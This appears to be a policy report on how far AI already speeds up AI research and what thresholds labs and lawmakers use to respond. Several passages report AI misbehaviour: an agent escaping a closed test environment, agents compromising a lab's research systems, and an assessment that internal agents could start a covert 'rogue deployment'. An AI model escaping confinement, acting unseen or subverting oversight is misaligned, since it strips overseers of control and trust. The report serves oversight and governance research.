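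Legislatures could be another check. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the UK House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the full METR report, and the company declined. On December 4 he asked again for a confidential copy, by December 11, in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He accepts that there is a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but argues that it doesn't justify withholding them from a committee that can read them in confidence. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the report.

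Byrne's argument answers Anthropic's stated reason well, since giving the report to a committee that keeps it private would not help a rival. The committee would still need experts to interpret the report, since even METR's researchers found that difficult.

### Numbers that labs could report regularly

A company can less easily pick flattering figures if it has to report the same metrics every quarter. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. The next table groups some of them by what they measure.

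| What the metrics measure | Examples |
|---|---|
| Whether AI could do the research | Tests on research tasks; randomized trials that compare people and AI |
| How much of it AI actually does | Staff surveys; AI's role in high-stakes decisions; researchers' use of time |
| Changes in budgets and organization | Number of researchers; use of computing power; capital share of spending; lists of what AI has permission to do |
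| Whether people still control the work | Reviews of how well oversight caught errors; incidents of AI subverting it |

A company can fairly easily use its accounts to calculate its capital share, the part of research spending that doesn't go to wages. The share rises as AI replaces human work, but it also rises when a lab buys chips faster than it hires people. Suppose a lab spends two dollars on computing for every dollar on research staff, so its capital share is 67 percent. If both kinds of spending then grow as fast as OpenAI's computing and headcount did after 2022, the share reaches 76 percent after one year and 84 percent after two, even without any automation.

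A lab could make the figure more useful by reporting the cost of running research agents separately from the cost of experiments and training. Agents do work that researchers might otherwise have done, so a rise in the cost of agents relative to researchers' wages would be better evidence of automation than a rise in total computing. Price changes would still complicate the comparison.

Researchers' use of time is harder to measure, and Chan and colleagues suggest that outside groups could help by developing time-tracking software. Suppose a researcher used to spend 20 hours a week writing code and four reviewing it, but with agents now spends four hours writing and 12 reviewing. The shift away from writing is a sign of automation. But if there is now eight times as much code, each line gets three eighths as much review time as before.

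Chan and colleagues call the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets the "oversight gap". A lab could widen the gap without cutting review time, by producing more work than its staff can check. AI tools could narrow it by finding errors that people miss.

Data on AI's role in important decisions would cover something that OpenAI's token counts don't measure. A lab could log each decision to start a large training run or drop a research program, and note whether AI advised on it or made it. Chan and colleagues would be especially concerned if AI took a larger role in such decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work.

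They also want companies to track whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. They consider the division of computing power relatively easy for companies to track, so Anthropic is unlikely to have dropped METR's check on it for lack of data.

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting systems, possibly publishing only industry-wide figures. This would protect trade secrets, but it could hide the lab that matters most. If four labs report a research speedup of 1.1 and a fifth reports 3, the average is just under 1.5. A regulator would need each lab's figure even if the public saw only the average.

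Some of the metrics don't depend on the labs' cooperation. Chan and colleagues think outside researchers could estimate headcount and the use of computing power from public sources.

### Which signposts are hardest to fake?

A lab that wanted to overstate its speed would have to distort different numbers than a lab that wanted to understate it, so the next table covers the two cases separately. It lists first the signposts that are most trustworthy and easiest to see from outside the lab.

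| Signpost | How hard to overstate | How hard to understate | Visible from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total computing power and number of researchers | Hard | Hard | Roughly |
| Test results of released models | Fairly hard | Easy, by holding back the best model | Yes, after release |
| Capital share of research spending | Fairly hard, if auditors check it | Fairly hard, if auditors check it | Only if published |
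| Uplift experiments run by outsiders | Fairly hard | Fairly hard | Only with the lab's consent |
| Test scores and pretraining loss of unreleased models | Fairly hard, if outsiders run the tests | Easy, by leaving out a model | Only if published |
| Researchers' use of time | Moderately hard, with tracking software | Moderately hard, with tracking software | Only if published |
| Spending on agents, lines of code and number of experiments | Easy | Moderately hard, because the lab keeps records | Only published totals |
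| Share of research that AI leads | Easy, by changing the definition or the grader | Easy, in the same way | Only published totals |
| Staff surveys | Easy | Easy | Only published totals |

Computing power and headcount are the easiest measures for outsiders to check because data centers and employees are hard to hide, but they are the least direct evidence of automation. A lab can double its chips without handing any research to AI. These measures are mainly useful for ruling out other explanations, as when METR used Anthropic's records to rule out faster growth in training compute as a cause.

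Results for released models are much more direct, and outsiders can rerun the tests. Epoch AI found the acceleration of 2024 this way without any lab's permission. Labs can inflate the scores somewhat by training for popular tests, so new or secret tasks are more reliable. Labs can hide progress more easily than they can inflate scores, because they only have to delay a release. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could be taken to show a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when METR adds the unreleased ones.

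The earliest warning signs are mostly inside the labs, where companies control access. An evaluator can make these signs harder to fake by choosing the tasks, selecting records at random and interviewing staff without their managers present. It can also compare related figures, so a lab would have to falsify all of them to hide a discrepancy. For example, if a lab reported that AI did little of its research but spent more on research agents than on its researchers' pay, it would have to explain what the agents were doing.

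## Which thresholds have companies and lawmakers already written down?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* each describe a level of automated AI research at which the company promises to act. All three policies are voluntary, and each company decides for itself whether its models have reached a level. The next table paraphrases the levels.

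| Company and level | What has to happen | What the company has promised |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated research | AI causes a lasting doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve | To pursue the relevant goals in its own safety roadmap |
| OpenAI, High | A model helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | To have strong security and other safeguards before deployment |
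| OpenAI, Critical | A model does research at a superhuman level, or produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months running | To halt development until it has worked out adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of a model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | To protect the model better against theft and review its safety before wide use |
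| Google DeepMind, automation | A model can replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at about the same cost | The same, with stronger protection |

### Anthropic's moving threshold

In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic set the threshold at an AI system that could either do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher or cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling means growth in training compute, with better algorithms counted as extra compute. Anthropic estimated that this growth had averaged about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. By "dramatic" it meant two years of growth at that rate in a single year, or roughly a thousandfold increase. A model that met either condition would need at least Anthropic's third level of security, which is meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing it.

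Anthropic split this into two thresholds in March 2025, according to the policy history on its website (Anthropic, 2026). If a model crossed the lower one, the entry-level researcher, the company had to set out the main risks from a model with goals its developers didn't intend, and explain how it had reduced them. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. It admitted that ruling out a crossing was getting harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

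Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Version 3.0 described AI that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the pace at which capabilities improve or researchers' productivity. In April, version 3.1 specified the pace of capabilities. By Greenblatt's rule, doubling that pace requires an uplift of about 5.3, while doubling productivity requires an uplift of only 2.

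In February 2026, the month Anthropic published the new threshold, its median researcher reported a doubling in productivity. On the loosest reading of the threshold, Anthropic would have already reached it by that estimate.

The company has since changed the threshold. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the policy changes since its last report. Anthropic (2026) put the current version of the policy, 3.4, into effect on July 8.

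### Has Anthropic reached it?

Whether a company has reached the threshold depends on how much of the speedup has to come from AI. In April, Anthropic judged its progress to be well short of "a sustained, AI-attributable doubling". Cotra describes the threshold more loosely, requiring only that AI is plausibly the cause.

METR's October estimate, a doubling with perhaps 80 percent of the increase due to AI, would meet only one of these two tests. A company that asks whether the pace has doubled, with AI as a plausible cause, would already have reached its threshold. If the company counted only AI's contribution, total progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast, assuming AI's share of the increase stayed at 80 percent.

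Anthropic has not announced that it has crossed the threshold, though it warned investors in November that it soon might. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 rated the risk from automated research as low, partly because the model's contribution to the company's research was "in line with current trends". This is not very reassuring, because a model can be on trend when the trend is about to cross the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accused Anthropic of "gaslighting" readers on this subject in the document for its next model.

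METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by mid-July, but the measurements are too uncertain for anyone to be confident either way.

### What crossing it would require

In earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models beyond a threshold until it had the matching safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, saying that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. It conceded that this had not yet happened.

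The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stronger measures are recommendations for the industry, and the company has said it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". If Anthropic crosses the threshold for automated research, its own commitment is to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. The roadmap is a public list of things the company intends to achieve in areas such as security and alignment.

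Anthropic writes the roadmap and can revise it. In April, having achieved its goal of launching several ambitious research projects, it replaced that goal with more detailed goals for those projects. So crossing the threshold would commit Anthropic mainly to continuing work it had already planned.

In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee defends the change by pointing out that the company could always rewrite its policy, and had warned that it might if its rivals made no similar commitments. That is true, but Anthropic no longer has to withdraw a promise publicly before going ahead without safeguards, as it would have under the old policy. Version 3.1 does make clear that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. Time magazine also reported in February that the company would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race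 and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

In June 2026, in the same essay that reported its eightfold increase in code, Anthropic called for a coordinated and verifiable mechanism for it and its rivals to slow or pause AI development. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, whom the Greek newspaper To Vima identifies as the essay's writers, argued that the world should have this option so that society and alignment research can keep up. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* describes the trigger as AI systems that improve themselves faster than society can manage the consequences.

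Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would support a pause only if several well-funded labs near the frontier, in more than one country, agreed to stop under the same conditions. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* noted that the company pointed to arms-control agreements but gave few specifics. Anthropic's trigger for a pause has no numerical threshold, so two labs could accept the principle and still disagree about whether to pause yet.

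### A threshold that comes too late

A threshold that counts only AI's contribution can also be slow to respond when a lab is adding computing power. For Kwa's example of a lab with eight times the computing power and an uplift of 3.52 after two years, Greenblatt's rule gives

3.52^0.55 × 8^0.45 = 2.0 × 2.55 = 5.1 times the original pace

The first factor, AI's contribution, has only just doubled. The next table shows the same lab over the two years, assuming both inputs grow at a steady percentage rate.

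| Months | Computing power | Researcher uplift | AI's contribution to the pace | Total pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 18 | 4.8 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 24 | 8 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 5.1 |

Research is twice as fast after about ten months, but AI's contribution doesn't double until month 24. A government that relied on the company's threshold would lose 14 months, which is more than half the time a quick legislature needs to pass a law.

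Anthropic's policy refers to the pace of capabilities, which rises less than the pace of research, so a lab might reach the threshold even later than in this example. Kwa thinks an uplift of 3.5 would basically require AI to do more than 90 percent of the coding. If so, a lab would hand over most of its engineering to AI before reaching its first threshold for automated research.

A company has good reason to separate AI's contribution to progress from that of new chips, because it wants to know whether its models are becoming dangerous in a particular way. The distinction matters less to a regulator trying to keep up with the technology, because if models improve twice as fast, the regulator has half as much time to respond, whatever the cause.

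### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's framework sets formal levels for a few risks, including self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if its effect is comparable to giving every researcher a skilled assistant. In February 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex had not reached High.

Its more recent figures make this harder to judge. By November, the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of agents a day, which suggests researchers find them at least as useful as a junior colleague. But agents working alone still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks researchers gave them, which a good mid-career engineer would not. On the other hand, an engineer can't work on 20 tasks at once. The definition has no rule for weighing an assistant that is much faster and cheaper than a person but less reliable.

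OpenAI's Critical threshold has two alternative tests. A "superhuman research-scientist" agent would meet the first, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator, meaning that it should give early warning. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on an online forum, objects that OpenAI gives no criterion for identifying such an agent, even though models are already superhuman at some narrow research tasks.

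The second test is a lagging indicator. A model reaches Critical if it causes an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3, two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024. In OpenAI's example, that would be four weeks, and the pace would have to continue for several months. This is the most precise definition of accelerating progress in any of the three policies, but OpenAI could still reach different conclusions depending on how it measured the improvement. Its pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as before, which appears to exceed the fivefold threshold, but the best capability scores across the industry have not risen any faster over that period. OpenAI would also have to show that a model had caused the improvement.

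In Kwa's example, a lab's research is about five times as fast after 24 months. If OpenAI applied its fivefold lagging indicator to the total pace of research, the lab would reach OpenAI's highest level in the same month that it reached Anthropic's doubling.

OpenAI makes a much stronger promise for its Critical threshold than Anthropic does for its doubling threshold. OpenAI must have safeguards during development, even for a model it never plans to release, and has committed to halting development until it specifies them. The forum post criticizes the framework for not defining these safeguards in advance. If OpenAI can define them after a model reaches Critical, it can also decide how long the halt lasts. The post adds that in the documentation for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked risk that no outside organization had evaluated.

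OpenAI has stopped work on its most capable models before, but in response to accidents. In September it paused training and testing them after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. Its leaders later wrote that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

### Google DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind's first level applies only after a model has made AI progress substantially faster, and the company decides what counts as substantial. The second level applies once a model can replace any research team at about the same cost, even if it hasn't yet sped up research. That standard is very demanding, since a model that could do the work of nine teams out of ten would not meet it, although by Amdahl's law it might already make research several times as fast.

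In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended the policy's safety reviews for advanced machine learning research to large-scale internal deployments, because those can be dangerous too (Google DeepMind, 2025).

In April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels" to help it notice risks earlier. One covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to hide what it is doing and recognize its circumstances. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the new levels as an improvement but finds that the framework still depends on the company's own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders. In November 2025 the company reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached either research level. That judgment is now a year old, and the company's newer models are much more capable.

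### Limits based on perplexity

The policies described so far are separate promises, so a lab that stops at its own threshold may fall behind the others. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that labs agree on shared limits. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing them on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, together with other measurements. Labs would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI.

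In Pachocki's example of such a milestone, a limit might stay in place until someone had developed a new way to watch models for bad behavior. Labs now do this partly by reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and he expects that method to become less reliable.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity enters a window of about 0.68 to 0.7. A lab would have taken 11 months to cross that window at the rate OpenAI's loss was falling before 2026, but would take less than seven weeks at the rate since February. If successive limits were this close together, labs would have to negotiate a new one every seven weeks or accept long stops.

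On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, broadened the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want labs to limit how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. A lab would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ".

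Altman and Brockman have proposed a sign to watch for and a kind of action, but not yet a threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not suggest where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen if a lab didn't.

Perplexity is also hard to compare between labs, because it is an average per token and labs divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a page of text equally well, each with a total loss of 700. The first lab divides the page into 1,000 tokens, so its loss is 0.70 per token. The second divides it into 1,300, so its loss is 0.54. A rule that stopped any lab whose loss fell below 0.68 would stop only the second. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look much closer to any fixed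 limit. Labs could avoid this problem by using the same text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters.

Cheating would be harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that gives zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on text with a Z in it, so it would pass any limit. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss a subtler one, or be unable to tell a trick from a real change in the lab's training methods. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would have to read the lab's training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities.

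They also worry about progress that builds up while a limit is in force. A lab that couldn't train a better base model could still look for better algorithms. If the limit were relaxed, or the lab broke it, the lab could use those algorithms all at once and nearly catch up to where it would have been without the limit. They would prefer to limit research on pretraining algorithms too. They still support the proposal as it stands, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance, because a delay is useful even if labs later make up some of the lost progress.

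### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in a December 4 reply and offered to work on shared measures. He wrote that labs must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he saw three problems with using loss as a limit, which 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes.

Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, so it can rank models in the wrong order. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first and allowed o3, the more capable model. Labs could also easily make a model's loss worse on purpose without making the model less capable.

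Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models with unintended behavior. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. A limit could therefore make models more dangerous even while slowing their development.

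Larsen and colleagues agree that labs might get very far without better pretraining. They think it plausible that further training could already turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite a perplexity limit. They conclude that such limits are incomplete, but not that labs should reject them.

Kaplan wants labs to track three things besides loss: the overall ability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last is the most relevant to whether regulators can keep up, but METR and Anthropic found the evidence on it hard to interpret. Perplexity is less relevant but much easier to measure, so it makes sense to combine the measures. Lorica similarly argues that the share of development work done by AI and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the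 usual measures of performance.

### What the laws require

No law in force in the EU, California or New York has a threshold for automated AI research. These laws mostly require companies to write and follow their own policies on severe risks.

The EU's AI Act mentions AI speeding up its own development only in its preamble, which lists models that train other models among possible risks. Its duties for the most capable models depend mainly on training compute. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A company could therefore argue that it has no duties under the Act for a model that only its own researchers use, even if the model is doing most of their work.

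The code of practice that accompanies the Act goes further by listing the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that companies should consider when they look for serious risks. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have done so. Signatories must divide risks into tiers and estimate when their models will reach the next one. Those forecasts could give regulators time to prepare, but the code lets companies define the tiers themselves.

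California's law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, including failure to follow the company's own published framework.

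The summaries are frequent enough to be useful, but California's law defines catastrophic risk by its results, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A lab whose research had become three times as fast would have to report this only if it thought the change made such an incident more likely. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, was amended to follow California's law closely, including its coverage of internal use. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

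These laws could in principle make the companies' voluntary thresholds enforceable, since a company must follow the framework it publishes. But Anthropic keeps its scaling policy separate from its legal compliance framework, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. OpenAI's framework has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but none for self-improvement, which has its own levels in the voluntary policy. OpenAI may deal with self-improvement under loss of control, but its promise to halt development at its Critical level is probably harder to enforce than if it were in the legal document.

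In the United States, the main federal-level commitments are voluntary. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, Altman has said that labs agreed under the White House Accords to establish standards and best practices for safety, and that perplexity could be part of this. In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing that would cover automated research as well as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Such a test would need a pass mark, and none of the laws described here has one.

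### A proposed ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026, but it has not become law. The bill would go much further, outlawing superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pausing advanced AI development.

A list of forbidden traits has two advantages over the companies' thresholds. The government would decide whether a system had crossed the line, and nobody would have to work out how much of a speedup was due to AI. But it is hard to choose traits that dangerous systems have and present ones don't. In a November 2026 article, the libertarian magazine Reason argued that the bill would criminalize today's AI. If so, the precursor traits would not work as an early warning, because the ban would apply to existing systems as soon as the law took effect.

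In November, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. People use that phrase loosely, so what the ban covered would depend heavily on its wording. A broad definition would include routine research, while the narrowest might apply only after a lab had automated nearly everything.

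## Which readings should make regulators stop learning as they go?

Twelve AI companies had published safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A company that reaches one of its own thresholds can change its procedures within days, but a government needs much longer because it has to pass a law, write detailed rules and find people to enforce them. If it starts only once AI is dangerous, its rules will take effect long afterwards.

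### How far AI moves while a law is in progress

Suppose a rule takes effect 24 months after the first warning. If AI systems' time horizons double every seven months, as they did from 2019 to 2025, the horizons will be 11 times as long by then. If they double every four months, they will be 64 times as long. In general, if the rule takes *L* months and horizons double every *D* months, they grow by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*) before it takes effect.

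The doubling time is uncertain. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, it estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. Over 24 months, that range implies growth of between 23-fold and 113-fold. For models released since 2024, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days.

| Doubling time | Growth in 24 months | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 6 months |
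|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 11 times | 3.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4 months | 64 times | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| 89 days | 300 times | 17 times | 4.2 times |

A regulator can use these figures to work out when to start on a rule. Suppose a government needs 24 months to bring in a rule and wants it in force before AI systems can complete half of the tasks that take people a month, or about 160 working hours. It has to start when time horizons reach 15 hours if they double every seven months, 2.5 hours if they double every four months, and about half an hour if they double every 89 days.

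AI systems have already passed all of these values. By METR's revised figures, the time horizon was one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and 3.6 hours for GPT-5 that August. The best models were probably past 15 hours by the spring of 2026, when METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. So a government that needs 24 months would be late if it started now, even on the slowest assumption.

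A faster government, with a lead time of six months, could wait until time horizons reached 57 hours if they were doubling every four months. But METR's current tasks can't show when a system passes 57 hours, so this government would need another indicator.

Forecasts don't solve the problem either. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (March 2026) describes a forecast that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a one in five chance of more than 40. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, one doubling short of the year-end figure. A government that planned to act at 24 hours and expected to have until December might have had only until June. According to the post, the 12-hour figure shouldn't be taken literally, because the tests include few very long tasks. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated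 the times for the rest.

### Deciding before a policy fails

Water managers face a similar problem, since a flood barrier can take decades to build and nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) proposed a planning method for such cases. Planners who use it treat every policy as temporary and prepare a sequence of policies that can replace it, whereas the Army's method, assumption-based planning, protects one basic plan from failure.

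Planners first work out the conditions under which the present policy would stop meeting its goals, which they call its tipping point. They then take the date they expect to reach it and subtract the time needed to introduce the next policy. This gives the decision point, the last moment they can start on the next policy without a gap in which no policy works properly. Each possible next policy has its own decision point, and the policy that takes longest to introduce has the earliest.

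*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) explains how to choose signposts for this method, with the Dutch government's program for floods and droughts as its example. Signposts close to the cause of a problem, such as sea level, tend to give earlier and clearer signals than those close to the harm, such as flood damage. But officials find damage more convincing, because preventing it is the purpose of the policy.

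The worst events are often too rare to show a trend in time to act on it, so the Dutch experts also watch averages. If the climate warms by 4°C by 2100, they expect a clear trend in the dryness of the growing season between about 2025 and 2035, and a clear trend in average summer river flow about ten years later. A trend in the extreme river flows that cause floods would be much harder to detect.

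For AI, regulators could track the share of research that agents do, which is close to the cause of harm, or serious accidents, which are close to the harm itself. Incident reports, which California's law requires, will convince legislators but may come late. Measures of automation come earlier, but legislators may not see why a lab's productivity should concern them.

Haasnoot and colleagues also match the response to the strength of the signal. A weak signal is enough to justify research and preparation, while a large investment needs a stronger one. For example, when the Dutch experts saw signs that the sea might rise faster than the program had planned for, the program commissioned more research but did not bring construction forward. Haasnoot and colleagues make an exception for measures that take very long to introduce and would be disastrous to introduce late, because it may be too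 risky to wait for any signal.

### False alarms and late action

A government that acts on a false alarm restricts useful research for no reason, and one that misses a real alarm lacks a rule when it needs one. Which mistake is worse depends on the rule. Suppose the rule does harm *F* if the alarm is false, and acting late does harm *H* if the alarm is real. On average, acting now is better if the probability that the alarm is real is greater than *F* / (*F* + *H*).

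The next table applies this to three measures. The costs are invented and have no particular unit.

| Measure | Cost if the alarm is false | Cost of acting late if it is real | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory disclosure | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Outside checks on new models | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Limits on automated research | 300 | 700 | 30% |

A government should therefore require disclosure even when the evidence is slight and the alarm is probably false. It needs much stronger evidence, though not proof, before it limits research.

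Regulators can get better evidence by combining signposts. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a dangerous acceleration has begun. Each of two signposts triggers an alarm in 80 percent of cases where one has begun and in 20 percent of cases where none has.

| Rule | Share of real accelerations caught | Share of harmless cases with an alarm | Probability that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
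| Act on one signpost | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| Act if either of two raises the alarm | 96% | 36% | 23% |
| Act only if both do | 64% | 4% | 64% |

The "either" rule suits disclosure and outside checks, because it catches nearly every real acceleration and 23 percent is well above the threshold for justifying those measures. A single alarm would barely justify limits on research. Alarms from both signposts would easily justify them, but a government that waited for both would miss more than a third of real accelerations.

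These figures assume that the two signposts' errors are independent. If the signposts always agreed, a second alarm would leave the probability at 31 percent. Haasnoot and colleagues recommend correcting for such overlap. Lines of code, spending on agents and the number of experiments can all rise just because a lab gives its researchers more agents, so three alarms from them may be little better evidence than one. An outside test of the finished models provides more independent evidence.

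### What forecasters would learn from a signpost

A signpost's usefulness also depends on whether it would change anyone's mind. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025) reports a pilot study of this, run with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

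They estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. METR defined this as effective computing power (counting better algorithms as extra chips) growing as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 through 2023. Anthropic estimated that it grew 35-fold a year over those six years, which amounts to nearly a two-billion-fold increase. If progress sped up that much, a law that took two years to pass would come into force after six years' worth of progress at the old pace.

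| Median estimate | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI did better than human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events | Above 18% | Below 0.5% |

Success at month-long projects would bring superforecasters and experts close together, almost entirely by persuading the superforecasters, since the experts' median hardly moved. It is still a valuable signpost for a legislature, where members who doubt the danger also vote. Both groups thought that beating people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench would reveal little, because many of them already expected it by 2027.

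Agreeing on the pace of AI progress would not settle disagreements about its effects. The extreme events included a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of the world's energy use within a year. Both groups thought these events more likely if progress became three or even ten times as fast, but they still disagreed about how likely. Superforecasters expected physical and technical barriers, along with human intervention, to prevent the worst outcomes. Legislators would therefore still disagree about whether faster progress is dangerous if a threshold were based only on speed.

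METR calls the results suggestive at most. Only 18 people took part, the experts were not a representative sample, and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

### An illustrative ladder

The next table lists three levels of regulation and a trigger for each. It is an illustration that no government has adopted, and other numbers would be defensible. The cheaper measures have lower thresholds and require fewer signposts to reach them.

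| Level | What triggers it | Latest readings |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory disclosure | Any one of these: agents run for more hours than researchers work; AI leads 10% of a lab's research; a new model makes researchers 1.5 times as fast as the previous generation did | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday at OpenAI; 26% at Anthropic; 1.8 times in METR's fixed-task experiment |
| Outside checks before internal use | Any two of these: models improve 1.5 times as fast as before; outside testers can't find the limit of a model's engineering skill; a lab's staff use a model for three months before its release | About 2 times at Anthropic; no limit found for Mythos 5; length of internal use mostly unpublished |
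| Limits on automated research | One sign of speed (models improve three times as fast for six months, or AI matches researchers at month-long projects) and one sign of weak control (agents subvert a lab's real research, or monitors miss a tenth of deliberate sabotage in outside tests) | About 2 times at Anthropic; month-long projects probably still out of reach; agents compromised OpenAI's research systems in July |

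**Disclosure** is overdue on this ladder, because all three readings are past their thresholds. OpenAI wrote in September that it and other companies should have to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. Kahn reports that at about the same time, OpenAI's chief scientist called for mandatory safety rules and for companies to slow down voluntarily.

Toner and colleagues suggest two tiers of disclosure, with sensitive details going to the government and a more general report to the public. They note that the US government could require private reports under existing powers, such as the Defense Production Act. That would shorten the lead time considerably.

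Workshop participants with government experience praised companies' willingness to share information informally. But a strict legal duty to report could give company lawyers more control over what officials hear, and a fixed list of metrics could become outdated. To reduce both problems, a law could let an agency update the list each year, and informal meetings could continue alongside the required reports.

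**Outside checks.** Anthropic has probably reached this level too, although its speedup falls just short of the threshold if we use the lower figure of 1.4 that Lorica mentions. The reading on testing is clearer, because Kinniment and colleagues found that research-related abilities were still getting harder to measure in November. METR assessed the overall pace only at Anthropic, so regulators can't yet apply the same test to the other labs.

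The checks have to come before internal use because a lab's own researchers are the first to give a new model real work. For its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. A check made only when a company starts selling such a model would come too late to prevent this.

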